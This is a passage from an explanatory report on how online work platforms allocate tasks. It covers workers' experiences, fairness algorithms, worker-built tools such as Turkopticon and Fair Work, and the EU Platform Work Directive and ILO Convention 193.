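Workers' beliefs about how a platform works can affect their lives whether or not they are true. One of Rahman and Sultana's participants had learned that the worker must always send the last message in a chat with a client, and felt pressure to reply within an hour. Another believed that a family holiday had lowered his ranking. Someone who believes such rules exist will find it hard to take a day off, though neither account establishes how the platform's software works. Similarly, Outlier's and Mercor's promises not to penalise refusals only give workers more freedom if they believe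 them.

### Sharing tips, accounts and the night shift

Many workers look for tasks together. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2019) found that crowdworkers help one another with administrative work and with finding well-paid tasks, although platforms treat them as independent. Ten of the 21 people Williams interviewed belonged to private groups. One was in a group chat whose members told each other about good tasks while they were away from their computers.

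Members of these groups search less for tasks, and some workers had made close friends through them. But if a private group hears about a batch first, fewer tasks remain for everyone else. Two of Lehdonvirta's interviewees complained that an "inner circle" kept its best methods and tasks from outsiders. Newcomers are probably the least likely to get in, even though they have more to learn than experienced workers.

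Some workers share accounts as well as information. In Bangladesh, a few of the more established workers ran small teams under their own accounts and took responsibility for the quality of the work. Others used a relative's identity documents because they were under 18. One man worked through a profile that a friend in the United States had set up with the friend's own phone number and bank details, and he earned much more than he could have as a Bangladeshi worker. A worker in the Indian study said that a friend sometimes used his account and that the app's selfie check did not detect it.

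Sharing an account lets people get work they could not otherwise get, but they all lose that income if the platform closes the account. It also makes platform records harder to interpret. If three people earn $12 in an hour through one account, the records show one worker earning $12 an hour, when the three earned an average of $4 each.

Newcomers can also try to build a good record quickly. One Bangladeshi trainer told students to collect five-star ratings by accepting as many small jobs as possible, however badly they paid. Pallais's experiment on oDesk suggests that this can work, but newcomers may have to do many badly paid tasks before their ratings bring in better ones.

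Workers who live far from their clients may have to stay up at night to get enough work. A 29-year-old woman in the Philippines told Lehdonvirta that she usually started at noon UK time with a client in London, worked until 10 p.m. UK time for one in North Carolina, and then spent two to four hours on MobileWorks. In Philippine time, her workday began at 7 or 8 in the evening and ended between 7 and 10 the next morning.

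One of Rahman and Sultana's participants also stayed up at odd hours because clients in the United States and Britain sometimes left bad reviews if she did not answer immediately. Abdullah worked late because the training centre's internet was faster when fewer people were using it. Both would appear as night workers in platform records, but a more flexible client would help only the first worker, while Abdullah needed a better connection.

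### Work for people shut out of other jobs

The same systems can bring work to people who have struggled to find it elsewhere. An unemployed electrician in the Indian study had approached potential customers in person and handed out his card without success. After a home-services platform connected him with customers, he could provide for his family and pay off his debts. A micro-task platform can also help someone with no local employer find work, but many more workers may compete for each task.

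Being able to work from home also matters to some workers. A mother in the Philippines told Lehdonvirta that MobileWorks let her look after her children and spared her an hour's drive to an office. Lascău and colleagues note that some crowdworkers cannot travel to a workplace or keep fixed hours, and that others live in prisons or refugee camps.

Allocation by software also lets some people escape favouritism. Shamim, a 27-year-old in Dhaka, valued online work partly because getting a local job often depended on family connections. An algorithm that ranks him by reviews may be unfair in other ways, but it does not use those connections to rank him.

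People can gain access to work that pays poorly or that they would not freely choose. Shamim had put off marriage because he did not earn enough, and he recommended the work mainly as a part-time job. Roukaya al-Hammada's report in the Data Workers' Inquiry, on Syrian refugees who label data in Lebanon, is titled *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks*. These workers may be better off with the platform than without it and still have good reason to complain about how it treats them.

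### How far the interviews can be generalised

These studies cannot show how common each experience is. Twelve of Rahman and Sultana's 34 participants (35%) reported automated penalties or bans, but the proportion among all Bangladeshi platform workers may be different. The researchers recruited participants through training centres, social media and referrals, so their sample may have biases similar to those of the surveys run through worker networks.

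Interviews with small groups can also miss a problem entirely. If one worker in ten has serious trouble with irregular work, there is a 35% chance that none of ten randomly chosen interviewees will have it. The lack of complaints from the ten CloudFactory workers is therefore only weak evidence that the company's earnings cap prevented such trouble.

Interviews cannot measure the average effect of an allocation system on income or health, because they do not show how the same people would have fared under a different system. A worker's account is much better evidence of what they did and why, especially when it describes their own behaviour rather than the platform's hidden rules.

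Interviews and workers' own research can also uncover problems that no one thought to measure. Alexis Chávez's report for the Data Workers' Inquiry describes how Mechanical Turk paid some workers in Amazon gift cards instead of cash, which made them more dependent on the company, especially in countries with unstable economies. An activity log would record a $5 reward as $5, even if the worker had to sell the gift card for less to pay rent.

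## Fairer ways to share out work: algorithms, worker tools and legal duties

CloudFactory's weekly earnings cap left some tasks for everyone, but it also stopped anyone from earning a full income there. Computer scientists have looked for more flexible ways to share out work by including workers' earnings among the quantities that assignment software maximises. Workers have built tools and proposed rules of their own, and lawmakers have begun to require platforms to explain how they allocate work.

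### Defining a fair share

Let *Y*ᵢ be what worker *i* has earned so far and *H*ᵢ the hours that worker has been active, including time spent waiting. Under equal income per active hour,

*Y*ᵢ / *H*ᵢ = *Y*ⱼ / *H*ⱼ

for every pair of workers *i* and *j*. Someone who was available for 20 hours should earn twice as much as someone who was available for ten. Exact equality is rarely possible, so the software tries to make the gaps as small as it can.

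Equality alone can be a poor goal, because two workers who each earn $5 an hour are equal, but both would be better off earning $6 and $10. Another rule therefore raises the lowest earner first:

maximise minᵢ (*Y*ᵢ / *H*ᵢ).

Either rule can apply to each assignment separately or to running totals over a week or a month. In *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019) found large income differences among drivers at a major taxi company and proposed that, over time, drivers should earn in proportion to the hours they are active. The software can then send the most suitable driver now and favour the others in later assignments.

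### What sharing costs in the two-worker example

In the earlier example, the software always gave worker A the $3 transcription and worker B the $1 labelling task, because this produced the most correct answers. If it swaps their tasks for a round, A's expected pay falls from $2.40 to $0.90, and B's rises from $0.80 to $1.50. The expected number of correct tasks falls from 1.6 to 1.4.

Over ten rounds, different rules lead to these expected results:

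| Rule | Rounds in which B transcribes | A earns | B earns | Correct tasks out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the most correct answers | 0 | $24.00 | $8.00 | 16 |
| Alternate | 5 | $16.50 | $11.50 | 15 |
| Give transcription to whoever has earned less so far | 7 | $13.50 | $12.90 | 14.6 |
| Raise the lower earner in each separate round | 10 | $9.00 | $15.00 | 14 |

The last row shows why running totals matter. In any single round, the lower earner can expect $0.80 without a swap and $0.90 with one, so a rule that ignores earlier rounds swaps the tasks every time. As a result, A ends up with less money than B despite being better at both tasks.

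Each swap lowers A's earnings by $1.50 and raises B's by only $0.70, because B gets transcriptions wrong more often than A and isn't paid for those. Alternating therefore lowers the pair's combined earnings from $32 to $28. The requester gets 6.5 correct transcriptions instead of 8, and 8.5 correct labels instead of 8. If a transcription is worth three times as much as a label, the value of the correct work falls proportionally more than the number of correct tasks, which drops from 16 to 15.

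The loss could shrink as B got better at transcription, which B never had a chance to practise under the original rule.

### Tests on real trips and orders

Sühr and colleagues tested their ideas on the taxi company's records. In *FairFoody*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2022) tested an algorithm on data from a food-delivery platform in three large Indian cities. It distributed income much more evenly than standard methods, with little effect on customers' waiting times.

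Both studies used real jobs but simulated the new assignments, so they cannot show how workers would have responded. A driver who expects the software to even out everyone's hourly income has less reason to go where customers are waiting. Workers might also stay logged in longer if time spent waiting entitles them to more work.

Fairer allocation may have only a modest cost for a company. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, Platform X lost about 1.4% of its revenue when it replaced priority with random assignment and reset its fares. Distance doesn't matter for micro-tasks, so requesters should lose little from sharing them evenly when most workers can do them equally well. They would lose more when skills differ as much as A's and B's do at transcription.

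### Including what workers prefer

Income is only one part of a good job. Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, designed an algorithm that also considers which tasks people like. It assigns work to financial analysts who check trading data for errors. For each analyst *a*, it calculates

*U*ₐ = *C*ₐ × *R*ₐ × *P*ₐ.

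*C*ₐ reflects the chance that the analyst will finish the assigned tasks in the time available, with more weight on urgent tasks. *R*ₐ is the average chance that a task contains a real error, included because chasing false alarms is dull. *P*ₐ is the analyst's average preference for the assigned types of task. It is based on a short questionnaire and adjusted because some people give higher scores than others.

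The software then multiplies all the analysts' *U* values and looks for the allocation with the highest product. Economists call this the Nash product. Doubling one person's scores doubles the product for every allocation, so it does not change which one is best. This property is useful because preferences have no common unit such as dollars.

Maximising the Nash product does not necessarily lead to equal shares. If the software maximised the product of A's and B's incomes in the earlier example, it would swap their tasks in only two rounds out of ten. A would earn $21.00 and B $9.40, with 15.6 correct tasks. A third swap would lower A's income to $19.50 and raise B's to $10.10, making the product slightly smaller.

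Checking every possible allocation would take too long, so Duckworth and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 500 random allocations, keeps the best, and combines and alters them over 50 rounds. With 65 tasks and ten analysts, it found better allocations than a method that assigned tasks one by one. But that test scored allocations only on the chance of finishing the work, not on the analysts' preferences.

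The researchers developed the system with data from a large asset manager, but for privacy reasons they published results from simulated data. They also simulated the "current practice" they compared the system with, using simple rules for how a manager might assign work. A high preference score means that the software gave people tasks they said they liked, but it doesn't show that they were less stressed.

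The simulated analysts had slightly more work than they could finish, whereas micro-task workers often have too little. If one person gets no tasks and scores zero, the product of everyone's scores is zero, however high the other scores are. A crowdsourcing platform would therefore need to calculate the product over a longer period, or count only people who had received some work.

### Requester reviews and the campaign against mass rejections

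Workers on Mechanical Turk could not change its allocation rules, but they could share information about which tasks to avoid. Turkopticon, a browser plug-in and database started in 2009, let workers review requesters and read each other's reviews while browsing the task list. Irani (2025) reports in *Turkopticon* that 20,000 people a month used the tool at its peak.

Irani founded Turkopticon with Six Silberman and later helped workers organise, so this is an insider's account. Irani is still critical of what the tool achieved. After ten years, volunteers were worn out and Amazon had done nothing about the causes of the problems workers reported. The reviews helped workers avoid bad requesters, but Amazon could leave the warnings to Turkopticon.

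Starting in 2019, Turkopticon became an advocacy group in which only Mechanical Turk workers could vote on key decisions. The workers also wanted to run the software themselves, but two who began learning to code found that it relied on technologies that take years to master. Volunteer engineers eventually agreed to maintain it under the workers' direction.

In a 2020 survey by the group, respondents overwhelmingly agreed that "mass rejections", in which a requester rejects a large batch of work at once, were unfair. Besides losing the pay, workers could lose access to later tasks. If a worker with 1,000 approved tasks gets 80 rejections in a day, their approval rate falls to 92.6%, and they need another 2,920 approvals to get back to 98%. A worker with 100,000 approvals would still be at 99.9% after the same rejections.

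Turkopticon asked Amazon to limit how many rejections from one requester could affect a worker's rating, and suggested ten a day as an example. Under that limit, the worker with 1,000 approvals would have stayed at 99.0%. The proposal would have protected workers' access to tasks while still letting requesters refuse to pay for bad work.

A few thousand people signed a petition, and organisers met Amazon during a campaign of about three years, but the company made no commitment. In 2022, one requester rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. According to the organisers, Amazon acknowledged that the rejections were wrong but would not compensate workers for the lost pay or the damage to their ratings.

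The group had more success with individual cases. It helped workers recover accounts that Amazon had suspended by mistake, and it sent the company weekly reports on requesters with poor ratings. In 2024, two years before Mechanical Turk closed, the group extended its work to data workers on all platforms.

### A script that tops up pay

Some requesters underpay because they misjudge how long a task takes. Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein (2019) built a tool for them in *Fair Work*. A requester added one line of code to a Mechanical Turk task, and the script asked workers how long it had taken them. It combined their answers and paid a bonus if the reward was too low:

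bonus = max(0, *w* × *t* / 60 − *p*),

where *w* is the target hourly rate, *t* is the estimated time in minutes and *p* is the reward already paid. With a target of $15 an hour, workers would get a $0.50 bonus for a four-minute task that paid $0.50.

In the researchers' evaluation, the times workers reported were close to those measured from their behaviour, and the script estimated suitable pay more accurately than requesters did. But the script did not count time spent looking for tasks. A worker paid $1 for each four-minute task would earn $15 an hour working without a break, but only $10 if finding each task took another two minutes.

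Fair Work was a working tool, but it was voluntary, so the requesters who cared least about pay were the least likely to install it. It was built for Mechanical Turk and had no marketplace to run on after Amazon closed the site.

### Allocation rules that subtitlers proposed

At Amara On Demand, a non-profit subtitling service, researchers could design allocation rules with workers and the people who run the platform. For *The platform belongs to those who work on it!*, Rozas, Saldivar and Zelickson (2021) observed the service for ten months, interviewed 25 people and held a two-day workshop with six Brazilian Portuguese subtitlers.

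Amara's more than 900 subtitlers mostly claimed videos first come, first served. One described waking up "with my computer right next to me" to get work in an inconvenient time zone. Some had used scripts that grabbed tasks as soon as they appeared. Amara responded by letting people claim only one video at a time, but this did not end the competition.

The workshop produced three ideas:

- **Taking turns.** The platform would offer each video to whoever had done the fewest minutes of work that month. That person would have 24 business hours to accept or decline.
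- **Reputation.** Subtitlers would earn points for quality, volume and meeting deadlines. New people would get short, simple videos and experienced people longer, technical ones.
- **Content.** The platform would match videos to people's knowledge, interests or recent work.

The subtitlers saw problems with their own ideas. One worried that a newcomer with a poor first rating would get too little work to improve, and suggested basing ratings on only the latest five or ten videos. Another objected to matching by qualifications, because some people with law degrees had become subtitlers because they disliked law.

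A few quality reviewers already used a spreadsheet to share videos evenly among themselves, so taking turns can work in a small group that trusts its members. The platform-wide proposals were still at the design stage, and Rozas and colleagues had not tested whether these reduced competition or improved working conditions. All six workshop participants had also been with Amara for at least three years, so the workshop included no newcomers.

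### What the EU directive requires

Amara invited its workers to discuss allocation, which most companies are not obliged to do. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, would at least require them to explain their systems. It covers software that affects people's pay, accounts or access to tasks.

Platforms must tell workers what kinds of data the software uses, the main factors in its decisions, how much each counts, and how a worker's own behaviour affects the results. Workers must get this information by their first working day, before relevant changes, and whenever they ask. Applicants must get it before the selection process starts, so a company that screens people with an AI interviewer would have to tell them beforehand what the software considers.

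The directive also gives workers these rights when software makes or supports a decision:

| Decision | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Any decision that significantly affects a worker | Explain it and provide a contact person who can discuss the reasons |
| Refusing to pay for work | Give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect |
| Restricting, suspending or closing an account | Have a person make the decision, and give written reasons by the day it takes effect |
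| A decision the worker challenges | Reply in writing within two weeks, and correct it or offer compensation if it violated the worker's rights |

The right to challenge decisions would address a common complaint about AI-training platforms. Outlier, for example, has told contributors that it will not explain why they lost access to a project. Some self-employed people do not get the rights to explanation and review, because another EU law already covers them as business users.

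The directive requires platforms to evaluate every two years how automated decisions affect workers. On request, they must also give regulators and workers' representatives the average weekly hours and income of regular workers. These figures would be new for AI-training platforms, but averages would not show how unevenly the work was shared, and the directive does not require platforms to report waiting time.

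Its health rules are narrower, covering only people who have, or should have, an employment relationship. Platforms must assess whether their software creates a risk of accidents or mental strain, and must not use it to put undue pressure on workers. A self-employed worker who is constantly on call would have to establish that the platform is really an employer before these rules protected them.

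Under the directive, if there is evidence that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that they are an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. An employee might be able to claim pay for waiting, because the EU's highest court counts standby time as working time if it severely limits what else the person can do.

None of these rules requires a platform to share work evenly. One of them bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, which could make it harder to protect workers' health. An algorithm such as Banerjee's, which gives tired workers fewer tasks, might break that rule if it estimated mental exhaustion.

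### Does it cover online micro-work?

The directive applies to work "performed online or in a certain location", and its preamble describes microwork and crowdwork platforms. According to the preamble, a platform's customer may also be another company in the same group, which would fit Outlier and its owner, Scale AI.

Sites that only advertise jobs are excluded. A platform with an open task list might claim to be such a site, but this would be hard to argue if it also screened workers, controlled who could see tasks and processed payments. Courts will have to decide the less clear cases.

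The larger gap is that the rules protect only people who work in the EU, wherever the platform is based. They would cover someone in Spain who works for an American company, but not someone in Kenya who works for a German one. The rules may also be harder to enforce for online work, because authorities often do not know how many people do it or where they are.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. All but four of the 27 missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four that met it were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had completed consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had introduced parts of the law.

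Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) counted only three countries the day before the deadline, not including Lithuania. On deadline day, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Stawiska reports that unions also warned of plans in some countries to weaken existing labour laws.

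A directive generally binds private companies only once national law implements it. Most crowdworkers in the EU must therefore still rely on data protection law, which drivers used in the Amsterdam cases.

### A global treaty

On 12 June 2026, after two years of negotiations, the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding international labour standard for platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

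It explicitly covers online work such as data labelling and content moderation, and addresses pay, social security and algorithmic management. Some protections also apply to self-employed people, including the right to organise and bargain collectively, protection from discrimination, and a safe and healthy working environment. Its coverage of health is therefore broader than the EU directive's.

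The treaty could also protect workers outside Europe, but it binds only countries that ratify it. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for strong protections during the negotiations, has called on governments to ratify it promptly. Countries that depend on data work for jobs may hesitate if they fear that clients will move to places with weaker rules.

### Quality and equal access

Requesters and fellow workers both have good reason to want tasks to go to proven workers. One Amara subtitler recalled that the service had lost clients because talented translators kept missing deadlines. When a client leaves, everyone has less work, including people who delivered on time. Wrong answers in medical labelling or safety testing may also harm people outside the platform.

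A platform that always gives tasks to the workers who seem safest never learns whether newcomers, or workers with one bad early result, are just as good. Its ranking can then appear accurate because the workers it excludes get no tasks that could show it is wrong.

By reserving a few tasks for newcomers, a platform can find out how well they work without adding many errors. Suppose experienced workers get 90% of tasks right and newcomers 80%. If newcomers do ten tasks out of 100, the requester can expect 89 correct answers instead of 90. The platform could start newcomers on easier tasks, as the subtitlers suggested, or have someone check their work. A requester who cannot accept even one more error could pay for the check.

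### Choice and speed

Workers who choose their own tasks can use information the software lacks, such as which requesters reject good work or how tired they are. Having the software assign tasks instead saves workers from searching and helps requesters get unpopular tasks done. In the simulation of Singapore taxis, assignment also raised drivers' average earnings.

First come, first served does not always get work to the client faster, because the first worker to claim a task may not be the first to finish it. A manager at Amara pointed out that someone could claim a video on the first day and not start it until the third, while another person was free to start at once.

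A platform could assign tasks and let workers decline them, but the time they have to answer matters. If each person has a chance *d* of declining and uses the whole response time *W* before doing so, the average delay before someone accepts is

*W* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

If each worker has 24 hours to respond to an offer and a 50% chance of declining, the average delay is 24 hours. Cutting the response time to ten minutes reduces the average delay to ten minutes, but workers then have to stay near their computers in case an offer arrives. For urgent tasks, a platform could let people sign up for short shifts and pay them to be available. For tasks that can wait, it could give workers a day to answer.

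### Open rules and gaming

Companies argue that workers will exploit any rule they know about. This is a reasonable concern, since some of Amara's subtitlers wrote scripts to beat a simple first-come rule. If a platform announced that it gave more work to people with more active hours, some would leave the site open when they weren't working. Publishing the exact signs of fraud or the answers to test questions would make those checks useless.

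Secrecy also has drawbacks. Workers cannot correct an error in a score they have never seen, and they may give up holidays or sleep to satisfy rules that do not exist. Some workers can still game secret rules, which favours those with the time, contacts or technical skill to work them out.

How easily people can game a rule depends on what it rewards. Platform X showed drivers its points formula because it wanted them to drive at certain times. A platform that rewards accurate work can tell workers this and still choose its test questions in secret. The EU directive allows this approach, because it requires platforms to disclose the main factors and their relative importance but not to publish their code.

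### Steady and casual workers

Suppose a platform has 400 hours of work a week at $15 an hour. It can give ten people 40 hours each, so that each earns $600 a week, or divide the work equally among 100 people, who each get four hours and earn $60. An equal share may suit someone who wants a little extra money, but it isn't enough to live on.

People who depend on the platform have a strong case for priority, especially if they have turned down other jobs to stay available. But reserving the work for them shuts out newcomers, as well as carers and people with health problems who can manage only a few hours. These are often the people who most need flexible work. If regular workers also get the best-paid tasks, casual workers get lower hourly pay as well as fewer hours.

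Amara's subtitlers first discussed giving everyone a similar monthly workload, which doesn't account for how much work each person wants. A platform could instead ask workers how many hours they would like and give everyone the same fraction of the hours they requested. If workers asked for 800 hours in total and 400 were available, each would get half the hours they asked for.

This gives people a reason to exaggerate. One subtitler predicted that some would claim to have "a thousand hours" and then miss their deadlines. The platform could give a smaller share of work to people who often turn down work they asked for, but it would need to make exceptions for illness and caring duties. Otherwise it would repeat the mistake of Deliveroo's reliability score, which did not distinguish between riders who were sick and riders who had overslept.
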